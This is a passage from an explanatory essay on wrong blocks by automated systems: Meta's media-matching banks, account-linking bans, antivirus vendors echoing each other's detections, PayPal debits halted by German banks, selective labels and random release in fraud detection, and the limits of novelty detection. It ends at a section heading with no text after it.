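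The user appealed. Meta kept the comment down but changed the reason from its rule on dangerous organisations to its rule on violence and incitement. It later admitted that both reasons were wrong. Of 215 appeals against removals of the same cartoon, 210 succeeded. But each successful appeal restored only one copy and left the entry in the bank, so the system could remove the cartoon again the next time someone posted it.

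One of Meta's systems, which looks for banked items with many successful appeals, alerted the engineering team at around the time of the removal. When the Board took up the case a month later, nobody had reviewed and removed the entry. The Board could not establish whether the engineers had told the teams responsible for reassessing the image. Meta restored the comment and the remaining copies only after the Board chose the case.

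The number of removals is not public. Meta verified it at length, then barred the Board from disclosing it, saying the number did not accurately reflect the quality of the matching systems. The Board called the number significant even for a company of Meta's size. The 215 appeals are a lower bound, probably well below the true number, since many people whose comments are removed do not appeal.

A comment with three views was unlikely to attract a moderator's attention on its own. Meta's software can find such comments because the company can set a bank to scan existing posts as well as new uploads. The comment was part of the existing stock $B$ in the cascade formula.

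### Meta's circuit breaker

The Board recommended that Meta reassess any banked item with high rates of appeal and successful appeal. It also wanted a time limit for removing a harmless image from the bank after someone flags it for review. Finally, it recommended that Meta publish error rates for wrongly banked content, broken down by content policy.

Meta partly accepted the first recommendation in its reply, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023. It said that most banks already had automatic alerts for spikes in appeals. When staff confirm an error, they move the image from the bank to an "ignore" bank, which prevents the software from taking it down again. Some teams also had an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses enforcement against a cluster of matching content so that someone can review it again. The pause starts after a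 small number of successful appeals if the ratio of successful to unsuccessful appeals is high enough. Meta expected more teams to adopt the circuit breaker but did not give the thresholds.

Such a breaker could work very quickly. Suppose it trips if the first five appeals against an image all succeed. If appeals are independent, the chance that it trips is about 89% at the cartoon's success rate, and one in 100,000 for a correctly banked image whose appeals succeed one time in ten. Meta had 210 successful appeals, far more than the five this rule would need.

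The breaker's weakness is that it depends on people appealing and on whoever decides the appeals, whether a person or an AI model, deciding them correctly. An image that only a few dozen people post may never collect five successful appeals. Meta also told the Board that its banks can provide guidance to reviewers of banked content. A reviewer who learns that a picture is on a list of criminal material may be less inclined to overrule the list, although this evidently did not stop most of those who judged the cartoon.

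Meta said that for some established banks, its teams identify entries with many appeals within 48 hours. It promised more consistent standards for time limits, but not a universal one. It refused to publish the error rates, arguing that figures for individual banks could cause confusion because a later step may correct an earlier error. This only partly answers the Board, which had asked for rates by policy, not by bank. The cartoon case also fits Meta's argument poorly, because the later appeals corrected individual posts but left the source of the error in place.

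### From posts to accounts

When Meta restored the cartoon, it also cancelled any strikes and feature limits that resulted from the removals. A strike is a mark against an account, and enough of them can lead to a suspension. A wrong entry in a bank can therefore harm the account of everyone who posts the picture, and a later moderator may see a record of violations on those accounts.

Platforms also act against accounts for being linked to other accounts. Banned users often come back under another name, so platforms look for signs of common ownership, such as a shared phone number or device. In July 2025 Meta announced that it had removed about 135,000 Instagram accounts for sexualised behaviour towards accounts featuring children, along with about 500,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts linked to the removed accounts, or nearly four for each original one.

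Nothing suggests that most of the linked removals were mistakes. Somebody who uses one account to approach children may well have others, and a ban that left those open would achieve little. But the method adds a second possible error, a wrong link between accounts. An innocent owner who is wrongly flagged loses every linked account, even when the links are correct. A wrong link can also remove the account of a stranger, or perhaps of a relative who uses the same tablet, even when the first verdict is right.

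Meta gave no error rates with its announcement, so the following figures are only illustrative. If 1% of the 135,000 original verdicts were wrong, Meta would have wrongly removed 1,350 accounts directly and about 5,000 more through their links. If 1% of the links were also wrong, they would add roughly another 5,000. Links can be much less reliable than this. In the Zalando study, most of the orders that Marchal and Szyller flagged by association were legitimate. A platform with data on devices and logins can probably link accounts more accurately than a clothing shop can.

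Some wrong bans of this sort have become public. In July 2025 BBC News reported that Instagram had wrongly accused a man in Aberdeen of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. Meta disabled his Instagram account and his linked Facebook and Messenger accounts, then reversed the decision and apologised after the BBC asked about it. In November 2025 YouTube closed the channel of Enderman, a technology creator with more than 350,000 subscribers, after wrongly linking it to a Japanese channel that it had closed for copyright violations. The owner denied any connection, and YouTube restored the channel. It is not established whether a learned model or a hand-written rule was at fault in either case.

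### How antivirus vendors came to copy verdicts

Some lists are built for companies to share. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body, runs a hash database for its members. According to the Center for Democracy & Technology, it covered 320,000 distinct images and videos in its 2021 report. A wrong entry in a shared database could lead several platforms to remove the same picture, and a successful appeal to one of them would not by itself correct the others. The police cartoon probably did not qualify for the forum's database, and there is no sign that the error spread beyond Meta.

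Antivirus vendors also rely informally on one another's verdicts. The website VirusTotal scans files that users submit with the engines of more than 70 security companies and shows which engines flag each one as malicious. It also sends samples to vendors whose engines may have missed a threat. A vendor that receives tens of thousands of new files a day cannot have analysts examine each one, so a rival's verdict is a useful hint and can become a substitute for analysis.

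Product tests made it more attractive for vendors to copy each other's detections. Kaspersky's *On the way to better testing* explains that testers with hundreds of thousands of samples could check only some of them. They classified the rest by source and by how many products flagged them. If several products shared a false positive, a product that correctly left the file alone would look worse, so vendors could improve their scores by flagging whatever the others flagged.

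In 2009 a German computer magazine tested whether a false detection would spread from one antivirus company to others. Its staff created a clean file, asked Kaspersky to add a false detection for it and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners flagged the file. In January 2010 Kaspersky presented a larger version of the test to journalists. It had created 20 clean files, added fake detections for ten of them and uploaded all 20. After ten days, up to 14 other companies detected the ten files. Kaspersky conceded that aggressive heuristics probably explained some of the detections. Its account gives no result for the ten files without a fake detection, which would be the natural comparison.

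The Slovak vendor ESET, whose product had not followed Kaspersky's, objected to the demonstration. ESET's *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010) points out that several vendors flagged only one or two of the files, and that one company's online scanner had merely called them suspicious. ESET also reported that at least two products later flagged a trivial program built with the same compiler and settings, and wondered whether someone had derived a general heuristic from the fake samples. If so, the error had spread beyond the ten files to programs outside the test. ESET thought vendors should validate samples before adding a detection. The two companies soon published a joint statement, Kaspersky's *Cascading false positives*, in which they agreed on the main points and called the problem a major issue for product testing.

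Panda Security reported in March 2010 that other companies' engines, including Kaspersky's, had come to flag one of Panda's harmless test files.

Dr.Web's chief executive told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that the Russian vendor had run a similar test without planting a detection. Dr.Web sent slightly modified clean files to testing laboratories and told them the files were clean. Seven products flagged the files anyway, and a week later about half of all products did. Ordinary false positives seem to be able to spread in the same way as planted ones.

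That raises the possibility of sabotage. Reuters reported in 2015, citing anonymous former employees, that Kaspersky had deliberately tricked rivals into flagging harmless files. Eugene Kaspersky, the company's head, denied it. The earlier tests suggest that the trick could have worked, whether or not Kaspersky tried it.

In a much larger study, *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (2020), Zhu, Shi and colleagues had VirusTotal rescan 14,423 files every day for more than a year and recorded the verdicts of 65 engines. Sixteen engines fell into five groups whose members gave nearly identical verdicts. In the largest group, of six engines, any two gave almost the same sequence of daily verdicts on an average of 98% of the files. About half of the files started with no detections, which makes such agreement easier, but the other 49 engines did not agree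 this closely.

To look for influence, Zhu and colleagues counted how often one engine changed its verdict within seven days of another engine making the same change. Several engines, including F-Secure and Comodo, often followed others. Timing cannot prove copying, because two companies may receive the same new evidence in the same week. An engine that had steadily called a file malicious had some tendency to draw others to that verdict, while an engine that had steadily called it harmless had even less effect. A vendor that correctly calls a file harmless from the start may therefore do little to correct other vendors' false positives.

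### Why agreement can be weak evidence

Suppose that two classifiers each misjudge 1% of harmless files. If their errors are independent, both misjudge the same file in only 0.01% of cases. If the second classifier copies the first, both err on 1% of harmless files, a hundred times as many. Most real pairs lie somewhere in between. With $f$ for the false-positive rate of each classifier and $\rho$ for the correlation between their errors on harmless files, the share of harmless files that both misjudge is

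$$f^2 + \rho f(1-f)$$

The correlation is 0 for independent errors and 1 for copied errors. The table applies the formula to the earlier example of 1,000 malicious files in a million, on the assumption that both classifiers flag about 98% of the malicious files.

| Correlation between errors | Harmless files that both flag | Precision when both flag a file |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 91% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 47% |
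| 0.5 | 0.5% | 16% |
| 1 | 1% | 9% |

A second detection raises precision greatly in the first row, but in the last row precision is the same as for one classifier alone. Even a correlation of 0.1 cuts precision by about half. Someone who sees two detections on VirusTotal can't easily tell which row applies.

Antivirus verdicts are correlated partly because of copying, but also because vendors license their engines to one another and some products have the same owner. *MalDICT* (2023), a collection of malware datasets, includes verdicts from 11 antivirus products that use BitDefender's engine to some degree. A single error in that engine might satisfy a rule that requires ten detections, although these products often add detection methods of their own.

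Engines can also make the same mistake independently because they rely on the same clue. Zhu and colleagues ran two harmless programs, a text editor and a small sorting program, through tools that scramble code. Malware authors use such tools to hide, and legitimate developers use them to protect their products from copying. About three quarters of the engines flagged at least some of the 80 resulting files, and about a quarter flagged more than 70% of them. The engines produced almost no false positives on 156 harmless programs that had not been scrambled. Many engines apparently treated the scrambling itself as a sign of malware, so a developer who scrambles a new product's code could face a dozen detections even if no vendor copied another.

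In *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time*, Joyce, Raff and Nicholas (2022) tried to measure how much of the agreement between antivirus engines comes from direct relationships such as copying and licensing. They analysed 25 million VirusTotal reports from 2006 to 2016, an earlier period than Zhu's. Direct relationships accounted for about 61% of the agreement over the whole period, and for 74% on average when the researchers modelled each month separately. The share grew slowly over the decade. Two good engines also agree when both are right, so these percentages don't measure how many verdicts were copied, but they do suggest that copying alone doesn't explain all the agreement.

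The obvious correction is to count related products once. *ClarAVy*, a labelling tool by Joyce, Everett and colleagues (2025), treats matching detections from products with known ties as a single vote. This helps when products share a licence or an owner, since those ties are on record, but not when they rely on the same clue and nobody has noticed.

Zhu and colleagues found 93 papers that explained how they had used VirusTotal to label files. In 50 of them, researchers counted a file as malicious if even one antivirus engine flagged it. Classifiers trained on such labels can learn the engines' mistakes, just as a company's model can learn the mistakes in its own past verdicts.

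Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AndroTruth*, measured a related effect using 8,172 samples of Android malware that experts had assigned to families, meaning groups of related malicious programs. Two tools that derive family names from antivirus verdicts, one of them ClarAVy, agreed with each other but contradicted the experts on 25% of the samples that both had named. Classifiers were more than 96% accurate when trained on the experts' labels, but only about 60% accurate when trained on labels from antivirus products. These figures are not false-positive rates, because all the files were malicious and naming a family is harder than recognising malware. But they show that two automatic tools can agree and both be wrong on a large scale when they draw on the same sources.

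### PayPal and the German banks

One company's failure can also lead another to block things wrongly, even if the two don't share lists or copy verdicts. PayPal often collects money for online purchases by direct debit, withdrawing the amount from the customer's bank account. Its security systems are supposed to filter out fraudulent debits before they reach the bank. In August 2025 the filter reportedly failed, and German banks began to stop PayPal's debits.

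PayPal confirmed that a temporary service interruption had affected certain transactions from its banking partners, and potentially their customers, and said it had resolved the issue. According to Meyer in The Register, the Association of German Banks said that banks noticed unauthorised direct debits from PayPal on Monday 25 August and responded in various ways. The association of German savings banks also confirmed the incident.

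The best-known details come from one newspaper, the Süddeutsche Zeitung, which reported that banks had flagged millions of suspicious debits and halted payments worth more than €10 billion. Business Recorder's *German banks halted 10 billion euros in PayPal payments on fraud concerns* notes that the newspaper did not specify its sources. An anonymous banking source gave Reuters a much vaguer range, from hundreds of millions to billions of euros. heise online's *Paypal* and TechRadar's *PayPal glitch triggers chaos as European banks freeze ‘billions’ in transactions* repeat the larger figure but attribute it to the Süddeutsche Zeitung, so they do not confirm it independently, just as two antivirus products with the same engine do not independently confirm a detection. The account of the failed filter also comes from the Süddeutsche Zeitung. PayPal's statement is compatible with that account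 but less specific.

If the account is right, the original fault was a false negative, because PayPal let through payments it should have stopped. Banks then wrongly blocked legitimate payments. The Süddeutsche Zeitung reported that some banks stopped all PayPal transactions, which means they judged each payment by the company that submitted it. Even if the failure had raised the share of fraudulent debits from one in 1,000 to one in 20, a complete halt would have stopped 19 legitimate payments for every fraudulent one.

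A bank might reasonably accept delaying some legitimate payments for a short time, since it can release them later but may struggle to recover stolen money. The halt also hurt merchants who were waiting to be paid. It is unclear how many of the halted payments were legitimate, and whether the banks' software stopped them automatically or staff ordered the halt. Even after PayPal repaired its filter, the payments still depended on each bank agreeing to accept its debits again.

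## Why do blocking systems learn so little from wrong blocks?

The German banks could release the halted PayPal debits later and see which ones their customers disputed. But when a fraud filter declines a card payment, the sale does not take place, and the company usually never finds out whether the customer was honest.

### Selective labels

If a thief pays with a stolen card and the payment goes through, the cardholder eventually notices the charge and disputes it. The bank then reverses the payment, which is called a chargeback, and the payment company learns that its classifier missed a fraud. If the classifier blocks the payment, there is no charge to dispute, so the company's records look the same whether the customer was a thief or the rightful cardholder.

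Researchers call this gap selective labels, because the system's decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes. *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper, illustrates it with bail hearings, where a court learns whether a defendant would skip trial only if the judge releases them.

Suppose a company blocks 10,000 payments in a month and later receives chargebacks on 2,000 payments it allowed. If every block was correct, precision is 100% and recall is 83%. If 4,000 blocks were wrong, precision is 60% and recall is 75%. If 9,000 were wrong, precision is 10% and recall is 33%. The company's records would be the same in all three cases. Complaints and successful appeals reveal some of the wrong blocks, but only when customers object, and many use another card or another shop instead.

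The gap also affects the next model. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk about Stripe's fraud tool, Manapat (2018) described a model retrained after a year with the same features and algorithm. It did much worse than its predecessor, both in testing and in use. The first model had been blocking payments all year, so the data no longer showed what fraud looks like when nothing blocks it. Manapat thought the drop was too large to be explained by criminals adapting.

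Reviewers can still check quarantined files and removed posts, because the content still exists. An analyst can open a quarantined file a month later and find out what it does, and a moderator can reread a removed post. If these items have no label, it is usually only because nobody has looked. The record of a blocked payment, by contrast, contains the amount, the card and the device, but not whether the cardholder was the one trying to pay.

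### When blocks become training data

A company that trains a new model has to decide what to do with the payments its old model blocked. It can leave them out, as Stripe did in Manapat's account, or record them as fraud. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) calls the second choice common practice.

Treating every blocked applicant as a fraudster can badly distort the training data. Suppose a bank receives 100,000 applications for new accounts, 1,000 of them fraudulent. Its classifier catches half of the frauds and wrongly flags 5% of the honest applicants, so it blocks 500 fraudsters and 4,950 honest people. If the bank records all of them as fraudsters and later adds the 500 it missed, 83% of the people labeled as fraudsters in its training data are honest.

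The next model learns to recognise these people and blocks others like them. Testing doesn't reveal the mistake if the test data carry the same labels, because blocking such applicants again counts as a success. Engineers who accept a false-positive rate of 5% will then set the threshold so that the model also blocks 5% of the applicants still labelled honest. If each new model blocked every kind of honest applicant that earlier models had blocked, plus 5% of the rest, the real false-positive rate after $k$ models would be

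$$1 - 0.95^k$$

That gives 5% for the first model, then 9.8%, 14.3% and 18.5%, while the measured rate stays at 5%.

Pombal and colleagues, some of whom worked at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, ran such a loop on more than 500,000 applications made to a large bank over eight months. About 1% of the applications were fraudulent. The researchers trained the first model on three months of data, set its threshold on a fourth and tested it on a fifth. They then moved forward one month at a time, for four rounds in all. In each round they labelled as fraud everything earlier models had flagged, plus the frauds those models had missed, and chose a threshold that gave a 5% false-positive rate on the relabelled data.

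By the last round the real rate had roughly tripled, although a bank relying on its own labels would still have believed it was 5%. For older applicants it rose from 8% to 30%. (The paper gives 15% for younger applicants in both rounds, which contradicts its own description and is probably a misprint.) Setting separate thresholds to equalise the two age groups' false-positive rates did not stop the gap from widening. Discarding the oldest training data seemed to bring the believed rate closer to the real one, but it widened the gap between the groups.

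The experiment is a simulation on one bank's data, and no applicant in it could complain. A real bank would probably notice before it turned away 30% of its older customers. The loop should also be weaker where a larger share of blocks is correct. But at the rates Stripe gives, about half of Radar's blocks may be wrong, so a model trained on them as confirmed fraud would still have very poor labels.

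The system's verdicts can be just as misleading about the items it did not block. *Argo-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents that analyse business data, includes a simulated delivery platform where some couriers steal orders. In the first half of the year, the platform's risk engine had warned 659 couriers and deactivated 203 of them, nearly all thieves. Of the 456 it left active, 254 were also thieves. An agent using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra treated the engine's decisions as correct and trained several models on them. Given one deactivated courier and one left active, its model ranked the pair correctly about 93% of the time. The agent then caught none of the 78 thieves it was supposed to find and acted against one courier outside that group.

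The instructions had pointed the agent to the engine's history. With shorter instructions that left this out, along with a description of the scheme, the same agent examined the delivery evidence and caught 40 of the 78 without banning any innocent couriers. The 93% measured agreement with the old engine, so it was a poor guide to couriers the engine had by definition failed to catch.

### Estimating the missing outcomes

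Lenders have the same problem as payment firms, because they never learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan. Their usual remedy is reject inference, estimating the unseen outcomes from those they can see. Two papers from the autumn of 2026 use large language models to help apply it to payment fraud.

*SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) describes a system tested on payment data from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. A language model gives each payment a risk level from 1 to 5, and the system blocks levels 4 and 5. Once a week, a language model also reviews past errors and proposes rules that block some level-3 payments or release some level-4 payments. An ordinary program checks each proposed rule against payments whose outcomes are known and admits only rules with enough support. In the test, outcomes take two weeks to become known.

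Level-3 payments go through, so it eventually becomes clear which were fraudulent. Level-4 payments are blocked, so their true outcomes are unknown, and Tan and colleagues use similar level-3 payments as a stand-in. If nearly all the level-3 payments that fit some description prove honest, the system may release level-4 payments that fit it too. In the test, this method produced the same family of release rules as the true outcomes would have, but the chosen rule was slightly too broad. The system would have caught a further 2.7% of all fraud with the true outcomes.

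Tan and colleagues could make this comparison only because all 16,140 test payments had gone through. Coinbase's earlier screening had removed other payments, and the stand-in may work less well for those.

The full system's precision was 5.4 percentage points higher than that of the language model alone, and its recall was 7.3 points higher, with almost the same number of blocks. The share of fraudulent money it caught was 19.3 points higher. Tan and colleagues suggest that this last gain was so large because missed fraud provides direct labels, whereas releases depend on a cautious estimate. The system therefore seems to learn more from the threats it misses than from its wrong blocks. There was no statistically significant difference between the full system and a conventional model that was retrained every month and blocked the same number of payments.

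Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, trained a blocking policy on 2.06 million approved eBay payments and 3.91 million that an older system had blocked. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to earn a numerical reward, and had a language model write the reward formula. For approved payments, the reward depended on whether a chargeback had arrived. For previously blocked payments, the policy earned a reward for blocking those with a high score from eBay's newest risk models or passing those with a low score.

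The researchers trained the policy on payments from February 2026, selected the best formula in March and tested it on payments from April to July. The table shows what share of the money each system blocked was fraudulent, at three levels of recall.

| Share of fraudulent money caught | eBay's production model | Policy trained on approved payments | Policy trained on blocked payments too |
|---|---|---|---|
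| 80% | 47.1% | 50.4% | 55.2% |
| 85% | 40.0% | 44.0% | 46.4% |
| 90% | 29.9% | 33.0% | 35.9% |

Adding blocked payments to the training data improved the policy at every level when the four months were pooled. Month by month, the new policy was consistently better than the one trained only on approved payments at the 80% level, but at the 90% level it did worse in three of the four months.

These gains don't show that the policy classifies the blocked payments correctly. Precision can be calculated only for payments with known outcomes, and the blocked payments have none. Their rewards came from another classifier, so an honest customer whom both the old and new models misclassify would still count as a fraudster in training. Qu and colleagues warn that the method can pass on the old system's bias, and they caution against treating the inferred rewards as true labels.

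### Letting a random few through

A company can find out directly what would have happened to blocked payments by letting some of them through. In the simplest version, the classifier flags payments as usual, but the company lets a small random share proceed and waits to see which ones bring a chargeback. The payment company Adyen calls this "control traffic" in a help page of that name and describes it as standard practice in the industry.

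Suppose that the company with 10,000 flagged payments releases 1% of them at random, and 40 of the 100 prove honest. Each released payment stands for 100 flagged ones, so the estimate is 4,000 wrong blocks if the company had released nothing. More generally, if payment $i$ had a chance $p_i$ of release, the estimated number of honest payments among those flagged is

$$\hat{N} = \sum_{i} \frac{1}{p_i}$$

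where the sum covers the released payments that proved honest. This is inverse-probability weighting. A payment with a small chance of release gets a large weight, because it represents many similar payments that remained blocked.

The estimate is uncertain because the sample is small. The standard error of a 40% share among 100 payments is $\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.6 / 100}$, or about 4.9 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about twice that far on each side, from 30% to 50%, which means roughly 3,000 to 5,000 wrong blocks. The price is the loss on the 60 frauds, partly offset by 40 sales that the company would otherwise have refused. Greater precision costs more:

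| Share released | Payments released | Frauds let through | 95% interval for wrong blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 60 | about 3,000 to 5,000 |
| 4% | 400 | 240 | about 3,500 to 4,500 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 600 | about 3,700 to 4,300 |

Even the cheapest version is far better than the chargeback records alone, which would look the same whether the system had wrongly blocked no payments or 9,000. Engineers can also train models on the released payments, if they are weighted the same way, and use them to compare any number of new models.

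Manapat recommended releasing more payments near the threshold, where the classifier is least certain, and very few with the highest scores. In one of his examples, a payment scoring 55 has a 30% chance of release, while one scoring 100 might have a chance of one in 10,000. A company can then set a budget, such as $10,000 a month, for fraud it knowingly lets through. But a single payment released at odds of one in 10,000 counts as 10,000 payments in the estimates, as much as all the flagged payments in the example together. Stripe's first estimates jumped as such payments entered and left the 90-day measurement period.

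The error calculation also assumes that payments are independent. A thief may try the same card ten times in a row, so Manapat advised releasing or blocking the whole checkout session.

Adyen limits its losses by never releasing payments of €2,000 or more, payments from high-risk countries, or payments it has refused several times in a row. This is sensible, but its control traffic then provides no information about these groups, so Adyen can't tell from it whether the rule against high-risk countries blocks many honest customers.

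### Threats that nobody should release

A payment company can calculate what the fraud it lets through costs. But a hospital that let suspected ransomware through to get a better estimate could lose access to its patient records, and a platform that released suspected child-abuse material would harm the child again and probably break the law. No statistical benefit justifies randomly releasing such items.

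Random sampling is still possible without releasing what was blocked. An antivirus company can draw 100 of 10,000 quarantined files at random and examine them without returning any to a customer. If 40 are harmless, the estimate is again 4,000 wrong blocks, with the same interval. The examination takes analysts' time. Release is hardest to justify for files and posts, but these can be examined without it. Payments are where a label may depend on release, and the loss from releasing them is usually limited.

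Analysts can run files in a sandbox, an isolated environment. Some malware does nothing if it detects a sandbox, so a file that appears inactive there is not necessarily harmless. Analysts may also have to examine the code, or they will overestimate the number of wrong blocks.

A platform can send removed posts to a second moderator, preferably one who does not know the first verdict. This catches misapplied rules, but a moderator who lacks the context, such as the meaning of a local joke, may repeat the original mistake. Child-abuse material is the hardest to audit because the law restricts who may view and store it, and reviewing it is distressing. Platforms can probably do no more than have specialists who already handle such reports examine a small random sample.

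Audits need to include some items chosen at random. An insurer can investigate only a few of its claims, so it picks the most suspicious ones. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) shows that a model trained on such investigations may never learn the right pattern, however many claims the insurer checks. The insurer could instead select claims at random but give suspicious ones a higher chance. This still finds a good deal of fraud, and because the chances are known, the insurer can weight the results in the same way as for released payments.

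For blocked payments, the closest substitute for knowing the outcome is to ask the customer. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes investigators who ask cardholders whether the riskiest transactions were genuine. Many banks now do this automatically, with a text message or a prompt in their app. A confirmation is good evidence but not proof, because a thief may also control the phone, or a scammer may have persuaded the cardholder to pay. A missing reply is harder to interpret, because honest customers also give up on payments. Sardine, which sells fraud-prevention software, suggests tracking blocked users who come back and behave well. This takes little effort but misses everyone who stays away.

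### Errors that stay hidden for weeks

Even when a system lets a payment through, it can take a long time to find out whether the payment was fraudulent. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021), a research agenda from the travel company Booking.com, says that notices of fraud take days to weeks to arrive. Manapat allowed 60 days for them, so a model that Stripe launched at the end of December had been tested on payments no more recent than October.

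The delay is worse for wrong blocks than for missed fraud. A chargeback can reveal a fraud within a day, but the company infers that a payment was honest from the absence of a chargeback, so it has to wait out the whole period. If it counts too early, it will mistake frauds not yet reported for honest payments and overestimate its wrong blocks.

Suppose a shop starts selling a new kind of gift card on 1 March, and the classifier blocks 500 honest purchases of it each month. With a 60-day wait, the first released purchases count as honest on 30 April, when the classifier has already blocked about 1,000. Even then the company may not notice, because a 1% release contains only about five of these purchases a month. They would raise the number of honest payments in the sample from 40 to 45, and chance alone can easily move that number by ten. An engineer who examined gift cards separately would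 find it suspicious that all five purchases were honest, but somebody would first have to think of examining them separately.

Random release is therefore much better at measuring the total number of wrong blocks than at discovering a new, narrow error. Its results also describe past errors, and *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) proves that old labels cannot guarantee today's error rate without an assumption about how quickly that rate changes.

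Faster sources of labels help. Tax and colleagues describe a system with two models, one trained on investigators' findings and the other on the slower reports from outside. Customer verification is quicker still. If most people who try to buy the new gift card confirm the purchase in their banking app, the shop could discover the error on the first day by counting confirmations for each product.

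## Can a classifier tell that it is facing something new?

Customer confirmations can expose an error like the one with the new gift card, but only after it has affected some honest buyers. If the classifier could recognise the card as unfamiliar, it could abstain starting with the first purchase. Ordinary classifiers can't recognise unfamiliar inputs, and the methods that add this ability work well for some kinds of novelty and badly for others.

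### High confidence without data

A learned classifier usually computes a raw score for each class it knows, then converts the scores into probabilities. The standard conversion, called softmax, turns raw scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

These probabilities always add up to 1, and none of them stands for "something else". An item unlike anything in the training data still gets a raw score for each class, so one of the known classes will still come out as the most probable.

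A classifier can be very confident about an input unlike anything in its training data. Suppose a fraud filter uses only the amount of a payment, and no payment in its training data exceeded €500. In the trained filter, the raw score for fraud exceeds the raw score for an honest payment by $z = 0.01 \times \text{amount} - 3$. With two classes, the probability of fraud is $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which gives 50% for a payment of €300, 88% for €500 and 99.9% for a €1,000 gift card. The filter is most confident about the amount for which it has no data, because the formula continues a trend from smaller payments. Low confidence is no better as a sign of novelty, because it marks items near the border between known classes, and these may be familiar.

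Large neural networks don't follow such a simple trend, but they have the same weakness. The malware-family study *FARM* (Guldemir, Olukoya and Martínez-del-Rincón, 2026) warns that softmax scores tend to stay high even for kinds of samples that were absent from training.

Open-set recognition means sorting items into known classes and rejecting those that belong to none of them. Out-of-distribution detection means recognising items that do not come from the same statistical population as the training data. The two tasks overlap heavily. Threat classifiers fit the first definition awkwardly, because every file is either harmless or a threat, so none falls outside the known classes. A new accounting program, for example, belongs to the "harmless" class, but the classifier learned the boundary of that class without any examples of such a program.

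### Three ways to score novelty

One approach is to measure how far a new item is from known examples. Software describes each item as a list of numbers, treats the list as a point in space, and computes its distance from its nearest neighbours or from the centre of the nearest group. The result depends on how engineers choose and scale the numbers. If one of them is file size in bytes and nobody rescales it, it will dominate the distance, and any unusually large file will look new.

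Another approach estimates density, meaning how common items with similar features are in the training data, and treats an item in a sparse region as new. Unlike a single distance limit, density can account for some familiar groups being tight and others spread out. But it is hard to estimate when each item has thousands of features, because almost every region is then nearly empty. An item can also have high density without being typical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely single sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but anyone who saw that sequence would suspect a different coin.

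Distances and densities have no natural cut-off. A distance of 7.3 means little until someone compares it with the distances of familiar items, and the conformal p-value makes this comparison. Engineers set aside $n$ familiar items, the calibration set, that they did not use to build the score. For a new item $x$ with strangeness score $s(x)$,

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration items with a score of at least } s(x)}{n + 1}$$

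If 4 of 999 calibration items look at least as strange as the new one, $p$ is $(4+1)/(999+1)$, or 0.005. Suppose the new item does come from the same population. It is then one of 1,000 interchangeable items, and its chance of being among the five strangest is at most 5 in 1,000. A rule that flags every item with a p-value of 0.005 or less will therefore flag at most 0.5% of familiar items on average, however crude the strangeness score is. With a bad score, the rule misses more of the new items, but it doesn't raise more false alarms. (The p-value is not the probability that the item is familiar, which would also depend on how often new items turn up.)

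Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, point out that the guarantee is an average over many possible calibration sets, whereas a company has only one. With 999 calibration items and a cut-off of 0.005, a particular company's true false-alarm rate will usually lie between 0.16% and 1.0%, and about 44% of companies will have a rate above the guaranteed average of 0.5%. A company with a higher rate will keep it until it recalibrates, because it checks every file against the same calibration set. Bates and colleagues construct stricter p-values whose guarantee holds for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%, but these sometimes detect fewer new items.

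The size of the calibration set also limits how rare false alarms can be. With 999 items, no p-value can fall below 0.001. A company that wants to flag only one familiar file in 100,000 needs at least 99,999 calibration files.

### What no method can do

The conformal guarantee covers only familiar items, so the rule may fail to flag new ones. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves that, without assumptions about what new items look like, no method trained only on familiar items can be guaranteed to approach the lowest possible error as its training data grows.

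The longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), sets out the conditions. One impossibility result concerns overlap, where some new items have the same features as familiar ones. Suppose a description fits 10% of familiar items and 50% of new ones. The method should treat items that fit it as familiar if new items make up 1% of the traffic, but as new if they make up half. The training data contain no new items, so the method can't learn from them which case applies.

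Even if new and familiar items never overlap, detection remains impossible when novelty may appear anywhere outside the familiar items and three further conditions hold: the available classifiers have limited complexity, any given item could be marked as new by at least one of them, and there is no limit on how many different items a classifier may accept as familiar. Neural networks of a fixed size normally meet the first condition. Detection is difficult because training examples are finite and have gaps between them. An item in a gap could be an unseen variant of something familiar or something entirely new, and the data fit both explanations.

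In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) removed the limit on complexity and found that detection could still be impossible, but that certain assumptions make it possible. If every new item lies more than a known distance from every familiar one, a method can accept anything within that distance of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts a new item, and it wrongly rejects fewer familiar items as the training data grow. Detection is also possible if familiar and new items don't overlap and the density of either group changes smoothly.

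Practical methods often do well on benchmarks, which is consistent with the theorems. The theorems show that this success depends on a fact, such as a gap between old and new items, that nobody can verify before the new items arrive. Malware authors have an obvious interest in closing that gap, and honest developers have no reason to maintain it, since they use the same compilers and code libraries as everyone else.

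### Ten years of Android apps and Windows files

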